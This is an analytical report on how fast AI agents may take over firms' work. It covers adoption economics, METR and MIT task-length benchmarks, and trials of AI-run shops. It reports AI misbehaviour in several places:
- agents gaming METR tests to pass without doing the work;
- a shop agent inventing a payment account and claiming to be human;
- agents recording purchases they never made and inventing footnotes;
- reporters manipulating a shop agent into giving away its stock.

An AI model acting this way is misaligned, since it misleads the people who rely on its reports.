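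Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, where they had the best data on the cost of accuracy. They identified 420 visual tasks and used a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurate each task needs to be. A firm that developed its own system would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of that saving would come from partial automation.

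When firms share a system, a lower error rate becomes worth paying for. If 100 insurers split the cost in the pet-claims example, each would pay $100 ÷ e, and the best error rate would fall from 10% to 1%. Li and colleagues similarly find that an AI service shared across the economy makes far more tasks worth automating, and that firms that adopt it usually automate most of the task but leave some human work. The shared-cost case is probably the better guide to agents, because an insurer rents a general model that its developer sells to many customers.

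The two models differ mainly in how the cost of AI rises near the top of its ability. Banerjee and Singh's premise looks reasonable for work well within the reach of current agents, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score was falling quickly, but it looks doubtful at very high reliability. An insurer might pay 30% more for an adjuster who makes a fifth as many mistakes. If costs rise as they do in the pet-claims example, the same improvement in an AI system would multiply its cost by five.

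The ten-step claim shows how both could be right about the same firm. Going from no AI to a single checked chain could happen suddenly, because it requires only modest reliability and removes most of the labour. Removing the last check requires a hundredfold fall in errors and saves at most an hour or so, so a firm that has to pay for that accuracy would keep its checker.

The distribution of the remaining human work across claims also matters. Suppose each claim takes ten steps and staff do a tenth of all steps. If they handle one whole claim in ten, the agent's chains on the other nine run without interruption. If they instead do one step in every claim because only a person can do it, every chain is interrupted. Only the first case resembles a department in which agents run the function and people handle exceptions.

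### Sudden firms in a gradual economy

Even if each firm switches overnight, the economy changes gradually when firms switch at different times. The economic historian Paul David used this idea in 1966 to explain the slow spread of mechanical reapers among farms in the American Midwest. A reaper cost the same for a small farm as for a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. As labour became more expensive relative to the machines, that acreage fell and smaller farms began using reapers. Most farms were neither very large nor very small, so adoption started slowly, sped up and then slowed again, forming an S-shaped curve.

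For AI agents, the cost of a mistake could be the equivalent of acreage. On the earlier figures, an insurer whose mistakes cost ten times as much as another's would drop its checks 13 months later if the hazard is constant, or 28 months later if it falls during a task. Suppose the costs of mistakes at different insurers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of insurers within a factor of ten of the middle one. The share of insurers that have switched would then take about 33 months to rise from 10% to 90% with a constant hazard, and about six years with a falling one. In the fastest month, 3% of insurers would switch in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Industry totals would therefore follow a smooth curve even though each insurer switched abruptly.

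Expensive mistakes can sometimes make a firm switch sooner. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, Alpay and Alpay (2025) derive how reliable an agent must be to be a better choice than a chat assistant. A slower agent has to be more reliable than the assistant to make up for the extra time, but the margin it needs shrinks as failures become more expensive. Their data are partly synthetic, but this result follows from their definitions. It implies that once agents make fewer mistakes than staff, the insurers with the most expensive mistakes could be the first to switch. Insurers would still switch at different times, but in a different order.

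Firms also differ in how well they use the same technology. Demirer and colleagues show that these differences alone can let the economy adjust smoothly even when individual firms cannot. In their model, no firm can substitute checking labour for manual labour once it has arranged its work. When checking becomes relatively cheaper, the economy still uses more of it because more firms find AI worth using. Their proof needs strong assumptions, including that all firms organise their work in the same way and differ only in how effective AI is for them.

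They also point out that economy-wide totals can't show how firms arrange their steps. Gradual national adoption is therefore weak evidence against abrupt switching inside firms. Researchers would need records of individual workflows over time to find such switches.

### When firms wait for one another

The smooth curve depends on each firm having its own threshold. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when people's decisions depend on how many others have already acted, using riots as his main example. His argument can be applied to an industry of 100 insurers in which one will switch regardless of the others, another will switch once one has, a third once two have, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first insurer sets off the second, they set off the third, and eventually the whole industry switches.

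If the insurer that needed one predecessor needs two instead, the first insurer still switches but nobody follows. The two industries have almost the same average threshold, but every firm hands over in one and only one firm does in the other. If firms affect one another in this way, knowing the typical firm's threshold isn't enough to predict what the industry will do.

In practice agents would keep improving while firms watched each other, so the calculation needs to include both influences. Take the insurers whose own switching dates spread over 33 months, and suppose that each would switch earlier as more of the others adopted. The pull is the number of months earlier an insurer would switch if all the others already had. If only half of them had, it would switch earlier by half as many months.

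A pull of two years would make the S-curve steeper, with about 12% of insurers switching in the fastest month instead of 3%. If the pull exceeds about 33 months, adoption reaches a point where each new adopter brings in more than one other, and it jumps. With a pull of five years, adoption would rise slowly to about 13% of insurers and then jump to nearly all of them, as fast as they could reorganise. For a bell-shaped spread of dates, the critical pull is roughly the time adoption would otherwise take to go from 10% to 90%. If the falling-hazard figures are right and that would take six years, a jump would require a pull worth about six years of AI progress.

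Users of an AI system share its training cost, which may pull more firms into adopting it, and Banerjee and Singh think this could tip a whole industry. The shared services described by Li and colleagues work similarly. Cost sharing could matter for an agent built only for fire claims and sold to ten insurers. It is unlikely to matter much for a general model with millions of users, because the training cost is spread so widely that one more insurer makes no difference.

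Dealing with other firms' agents could give a firm a stronger incentive to adopt its own. An insurer gains more from a negotiating agent once garages and policyholders have agents too, as Educating Silicon expects. Until then, each firm has a reason to wait for the others, which delays the change and could make it sudden. But the incentive depends on adoption by other kinds of firm, so insurers could all be ready and still be waiting for garages.

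The effect of competition is harder to judge. When automated insurers cut their prices, a slower rival has to cut its costs or lose customers, which is the pressure Critch describes. But an insurer that has already lost half its customers has half as many claims over which to spread the cost of reorganising, so switching may be worth less to it than before, and it might shrink or close instead. Its work would still pass to agents, but only as fast as its customers moved to automated firms.

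One firm's adoption can also discourage others from adopting. If the first insurers to use sales agents annoy customers, a risk Educating Silicon raises for Pointy, each adopter makes the next one's agents less useful. Early adopters may also hire the few people who know how to connect agents to old record systems. Effects like these weaken the incentive to follow other firms and make adoption more gradual.

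### What an economy-wide jump would require

Most firms would hand over much of their work within a few months only if the work inside each firm were closely connected, through multiplying qualities, shared checks or learning. Otherwise each firm would hand over one type of task at a time, and there would be no large switches within firms to add up to one across the economy.

The firms would then have to switch at nearly the same time. Their thresholds could be close together compared with the pace of AI progress, as they might be among small software companies that use the same tools and face similar losses from errors. A single release could also be good enough to carry most firms past their thresholds at once. With the spread assumed for insurers and a constant hazard, that release would need a time horizon more than 300 times as long as its predecessor's to take adoption from 10% to 90%.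 AI developers could produce a smaller version of this jump by withholding several generations of agent and then selling the latest one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The remaining possibility is that the pull is strong enough to outweigh the differences between firms, but nobody has measured it for AI agents.

Abrupt switching also requires firms to act quickly once switching saves money. The ten-step claim suggests they would have little reason to hurry, because the saving just past a threshold is close to zero. A firm that waits six months for its competitors to find the problems loses little, unless those competitors take its customers.

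All this would have to happen in many industries at once. Insurers, hospitals and builders differ from one another in wages, old systems and the cost of mistakes much more than insurers differ among themselves, so an economy-wide jump needs either a larger leap in capability or adoption in one industry that spurs adoption in others. The differences are widest for the final check, since an unnoticed error might cost a few dollars on a spoiled-food claim and millions on a factory fire. A sudden, widespread move to long chains of AI work with a person checking the result is therefore more plausible than one to full AI operation.

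## Tests of how success falls with task length

Two groups have tested how AI's success rate changes as tasks get longer, and their results differ widely. METR finds that software agents succeed much less often on longer tasks. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, finds only a slight decline on text-based work from across the economy. On METR's curve, agents would take about four years to go from failing nine in ten tasks of a given length to completing nine in ten. On the MIT curve, that would take about twelve years.

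### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 66 new short tasks and two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST. METR has since added longer tasks and removed some faulty ones.

Next, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes half an hour and another takes two hours, METR counts it as a one-hour task. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

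METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each main task, about a thousand runs in all. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the earlier version.) Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, so reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

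ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₁₀(H ÷ t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when the agent succeeds half the time, so H is the 50% horizon. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by b, so b measures how steeply the curve falls.

The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, so an agent's 50% and 80% horizons determine b. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 and 27 minutes give a b of about 1.35. That curve implies the model succeeds on 79% of half-hour tasks and about 50% of five-hour ones.

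### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least sixteen hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. METR's figures for GPT-5 are relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), and those for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The last column of the table is derived from the two horizons.

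| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Steepness (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.35 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | 2.3 or less |

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at different rates. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. The 80% horizon then grew about ninefold in five months. An insurer that needed 80% success would have seen almost no progress in late 2025 and a large gain in the spring. Some of this is probably noise, and METR changed its set of tasks in between. Even so, a smooth trend in the 50% horizon doesn't guarantee smooth progress toward the reliability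 a firm needs.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the enlarged set of tasks, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That is about twice the pace METR first reported.

Two outside analyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it was. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR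 gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from two minutes to thirty, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If insurance work followed the same pattern, agents would become good enough to take over ten-minute spoilage claims and half-hour pet claims at nearly the same time, with a longer wait before they could take over work that takes a day.

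### Why METR distrusts values above sixteen hours

To find an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said that leading models had almost exhausted even the enlarged set. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at twelve hours, with a range of five to 66. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable.

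In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus argues that METR's tests seem to have reached their limit only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that they could still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon at that threshold is well within the range METR can measure. The 80% horizon is also more useful to a firm than the 50% horizon.

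METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

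Those results matter for a handover because management is mostly judgement. Deciding how hard to pursue suspected fraud, for example, is more like designing a good test than fixing a bug. The results also suggest that a single time horizon can't describe an agent's readiness to run a firm, however long METR's tasks become.

### A much flatter curve for text-based work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on far more kinds of work. They collected one or two concrete cases of each of 6,648 O*NET tasks, 12,078 cases in all, and gave each case to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then rated more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would judge them. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer as it was, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an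 average worker's.

The models scored at least 7 on 60% of answers, at least 8 on about 50%, and 9 on 27%. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. In the July 2026 version of the study, each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27. When the researchers analysed METR's data in the same way, the drop was 1.08, and for Opus 4.5 alone it was 1.35.

The next table compares Opus 4.5's curve with the MIT curve, then projects each a year ahead at the pace measured in its own tests. METR's horizons double about every four months. In the MIT data, the length of task that leading models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months.

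| Time a person needs | METR tests, Opus 4.5 | One year later | MIT tests, all models | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 97% | 70% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 93% | 65% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 85% | 61% | 69% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 71% | 57% | 66% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 57% | 54% | 63% |

Success on eight-hour tasks rises by nearly 30 percentage points in a year on the METR curve but by only 9 on the MIT curve, even though the MIT doubling time is shorter. This is because doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate less on a flatter curve. If an agent succeeds on half the tasks of a given length, one doubling raises that to 60% on Opus 4.5's curve but only to 52% on the MIT curve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to describe progress by the rise in success rates, which they put at 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

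They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because agents go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one length of task after another. The flat pattern is a "rising tide", in which success improves slowly on short and long tasks together. Even the wave takes years in METR's data. On Opus 4.5's curve, success on tasks of a given length takes 3.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and on the steepest curve in the first table it takes about two. The rising tide takes about twelve years. Neither pattern is fast enough to explain a firm handing over work within months, so that would need another cause, such as the cost thresholds in the economic models.

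A flat curve also makes time horizon almost useless as a trigger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes during the study. On a curve as flat as theirs, a model with an 80% horizon of five minutes has a 50% horizon of nearly six working years. That figure is far outside the data, but it shows how little an insurer could learn from a 50% horizon about how long a task it could safely hand over.

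The study gives weaker evidence about individual tasks. Suppose an insurer has a hundred types of claim, and agents go from always failing to always succeeding on each type overnight. If the dates of these jumps fall at random over twelve years, regardless of how long the claims take, average success will rise slowly and the curve of success against task length will be flat, even though each handover could be sudden. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from doing badly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their averages don't establish that, because each model answered a case only once and the researchers didn't follow the same case as models improved. The averages do make it less likely that whole occupations, which combine many tasks, will change that fast.

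### Why the two curves differ

METR tests programming, but the subject doesn't seem to be the reason its curve is steep. The MIT data include 5,755 ratings of work in computing and mathematics, where the log-odds fell by 0.29 per tenfold increase in length, almost the same as overall. In about half of the 22 groups of occupations, length made no statistically detectable difference.

Pooling many models can't explain the difference either. Mixing strong models with weak ones tends to flatten a curve, so Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of their models separately, and the curves were still much flatter than METR's. Separating METR's models seems to widen the gap, since the single models in the first table have a steepness of 1.35 to 2.3, compared with 1.08 for METR's pooled data.

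The MIT ratings are a more plausible source of the difference, though leniency alone doesn't explain it. If raters had been too generous in accepting "minimally sufficient" work, the curve should be steeper under a stricter standard, but it is slightly flatter, with a slope of 0.21 for answers better than an average worker's. Careless ratings would flatten the curve, but about three-quarters of them would have to be random to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27.

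Raters may still miss more mistakes in longer tasks. An experienced adjuster can spot a clumsy letter, but may not notice that a report on a factory fire relies on the wrong exclusion unless she checks the policy. A METR program that runs the agent's code would catch many such errors. But human reviewers who look closely also find faults that automatic tests miss. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

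The tests probably differ most in what the model has to do. A METR agent works through many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. The MIT models wrote a single answer of up to 700 words from a prompt that already contained all the relevant information. An adjuster might spend most of a sixty-hour fire claim visiting the site, interviewing people and finding documents. If the prompt supplies the results, only the last hour or two of work remains, but the study still records the full sixty hours a person would need.

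Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should instead have made the curve steeper by holding models back on long tasks. That is reasonable, but the limit seldom mattered, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. Supplying the information probably had the larger effect.

Some long tasks in the MIT data may also consist of many short ones, such as checking forty invoices, which METR would not count as a long task.

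The choice of tasks may have flattened the MIT curve further. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. If those tasks were mostly long, the screening removed many likely failures from the long end of the curve. METR's very short tasks could make its curve steeper, because almost every model gets them right. Mertens and colleagues checked this by removing the shortest tasks from METR's data, which lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. They also considered whether errors in the reported task lengths could explain the gap, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain all of it.

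Both curves could therefore be accurate for different parts of the work on an insurance claim. The MIT results are the better guide to how well an agent would draft a decision letter from a complete file. METR's are the better guide to how well it would take a claim from the first phone call to payment, which is the kind of work a handover mainly depends on. Nobody has published either curve for agents that handle real insurance claims.

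### Whether an agent succeeds twice

METR's repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This makes the usual calculation of what reruns cost less reliable, because that calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. Based on GPT-5's figures, an insurer with a perfect way to check results and unlimited reruns could raise its success rate from about half to two-thirds at most.

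Six runs are also too few to show that an agent is dependable. An agent that fails one time in ten still has a 53% chance of completing the same task six times in a row. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred runs, an insurer would need about 300 runs without a failure. That is practical for pet claims, which arrive in large numbers and cost little to check, but close to impossible for factory fires, where the insurer most needs proof of reliability.

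Rabanser and colleagues, who proposed the consistency score described earlier, tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A firm that waits for predictable agents may therefore wait longer than the growth in time horizons suggests.

### Tests closer to whole jobs

One way to find out whether an agent can do a job is to give it some of the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its writers tried in February 2026 to hand over three tasks that staff had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and asked whether he would use the result.

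The longest task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, which he guessed would take a person several days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced a working site, but the model's predictions on it were badly wrong and some features were missing. He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

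The third task, a two-hour chore, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text but left out some footnotes and invented the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

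His forecasts don't follow task length. He gave the website an even chance of success by late 2027 or early 2028, the two-hour chore by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. The website is the longest task but comes first because it is mostly programming. He notes that METR's horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to three to eight minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to an insurer whose records sit in old systems that can only be used through the screen.

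This is one person's judgement of three tasks, and developers have since replaced all of those agents. The test is still useful because any firm could repeat it on its own work every few months. He expects his job to remain even after AI can do these tasks. Once AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, for example, the hard part is asking good follow-ups during the recording.

The Remote Labor Index, launched by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests whether agents can complete whole projects. It uses 240 pieces of paid freelance work, such as architectural drawings, animations and video games, and people judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of them, though much stronger agents have appeared since. The MIT models, tested up to the same autumn, produced usable answers 60% of the time. The kinds of work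 differ, but a gap that large suggests that delivering a complete project is much harder than writing a good answer about one.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam reports that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

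Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster, so correcting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The growth of the gap is also hard to interpret, because staff may give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve. Naam's figures are good evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to a firm's own work, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed.

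In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that is closer to a firm's decision. An agent is the better buy only below its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster.

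METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the contest is a single task on which people had already come close to the best possible result. If an insurer could measure the same thing for its own projects, it would know the job size above which a person is cheaper than an agent. It can't learn this from a time horizon.

### Months without supervision

None of these tests leaves an agent in charge of anything for months. METR stops each run at a time or token limit, and the models in the MIT study gave one answer. Even a sixteen-hour horizon covers only two working days, and Marcus points out that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

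Agents running a claims department for six months would also face problems that the tests mostly leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR itself acknowledges. METR's tasks involve no negotiation with other agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize a single mistake. They also come with clear instructions, whereas agents running a department would have to notice that storm claims were rising or that a garage had begun to overcharge, and decide what to do before anyone gave them a task.

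Longer tests would be expensive and slow. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the training contest, one person's attempt at a month-long task would cost about $24,000, and METR would need several attempts at each of many tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent could complete a month without a serious failure at least 90% of the time, an evaluator would need 29 month-long runs with no serious failures. The runs could happen at the same time, but each would need its own customers, suppliers and money. A six-month test would take longer than the horizon now takes to double, so the agent would probably be out of date by the time the results arrived. Researchers who want evidence about longer periods have mostly given an agent one small business to run and observed the results.

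## Trials of businesses run by AI agents

Four of these trials are documented well enough to compare. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique with an agent as its manager. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup in which agents held almost every post. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a bank account each and told them to make money. No outsider has yet verified a profit in any of the four trials.

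| Trial | Model | Budget | Duration | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A small starting balance, amount not given | About a month in spring 2025 | Loss |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Not given | Several months, to December 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end, by Anthropic's account |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Since April 2026 | Down $62,000 after four months |
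| HurumoAI | Not named; agents from the platform Lindy.AI | Not given | At least three months | No revenue by May 2026 |
| Bottleneck Labs | Seven, including Qwen 3.8, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $300 each | Up to 72 hours | No revenue |

### One shop under successive models

The first Project Vend shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and acted as the agent's wholesaler without telling it.

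A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When staff began ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The agent also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

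For one night and the following morning, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Results improved after Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), the company's report on the second phase, says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had machines in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers in a database, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering.

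This is the only one of the four trials in which successive models ran the same business, but Anthropic changed the tools and instructions along with the models, so it is hard to tell how much the better models helped. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. A firm might therefore have got much of the improvement by giving the old model a checklist, which makes the trial weak evidence for a capability threshold.

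Anthropic also tried having a second agent, Seymour Cash, manage the first as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the item's full price. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management, and notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots.

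In full AI operation, agents check one another's work, but a checker with the same weaknesses as the worker may miss most of the errors. A third agent, which only designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was separate.

The shop became profitable well before Anthropic was ready to let it run unsupervised. Anthropic still gave the agent no means of paying suppliers, so that a human had to check each purchase. Employees also had to intervene in the agents' bad deals. The agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the January price of onions when someone told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

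Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods using six models, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It then estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue, and asked Andon Labs for guidance before cancelling them.

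Nine months later Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said of the machine at Anthropic that he didn't think humans could do much better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports the remark but no sales or profit figures. A similar agent did less well in a demonstration for the magazine Fortune, in which about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson conceded that such agents do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once.

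### Andon Market

Andon Labs said in its launch post that it opened a shop because running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models (quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to run the business.

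Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. To buy something, customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want.

bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 soon after opening and that Luna calculated it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If Luna meant sales, the target was too low. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie* (2026) puts the clerks' pay at $22 to $24 an hour, so two full-time clerks cost about $8,000 a month. Wages and rent together come to about $15,500 a month before the shop buys any stock, while sales of $500 a day bring in only $15,000.

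The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the New York Times. Rent accounted for $30,000 of that. In September 2026, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that the original $100,000 was "down to $60,000". The two figures conflict, since a $62,000 loss would have left $38,000.

The same reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. That may reflect poor sales as much as expensive computing, and a shop with sales that poor couldn't pay a human manager either. When another journalist visited, two customers had come in during the first hour of the clerk's shift and neither had bought anything.

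Some of Luna's mistakes closed the shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not schedule any staff for opening day, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel, and it ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff washroom, then put them on sale. One clerk told the Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

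In August 2026 the shop dismissed a clerk for lateness, and press accounts contradict each other on whether Luna had given warnings. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the clerk was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna gave progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Entrepreneur counts 27 late arrivals by employees and reports that Luna only ever replied with some version of "no worries". LobsterBlog, a commentary site, attributes the 27 to two businesses, the shop and a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, and says the agents gave no warnings. The counts could both be right, since the 17 covers a single clerk and the 27 a whole staff.

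There is less dispute that Andon Labs started the dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy into the staff handbook months before, but the handbook then "disappeared from Luna's memory", according to Andon Labs, quoted in Barmann (2026), *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Andon Labs told the agent to search for its own rules and asked whether the clerk was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and changed its advice only after a manager made clear which outcome Andon Labs wanted. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the clerk much sooner. Luna then rushed to replace the clerk, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview.

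### Executives who invented their work

Ratliff and an agent called Kyle were joint chief executives of HurumoAI. Other agents ran technology, sales and human resources, and a human intern reported to one of them. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the platform gave each agent a persona, an email address, a Slack account and a phone number.

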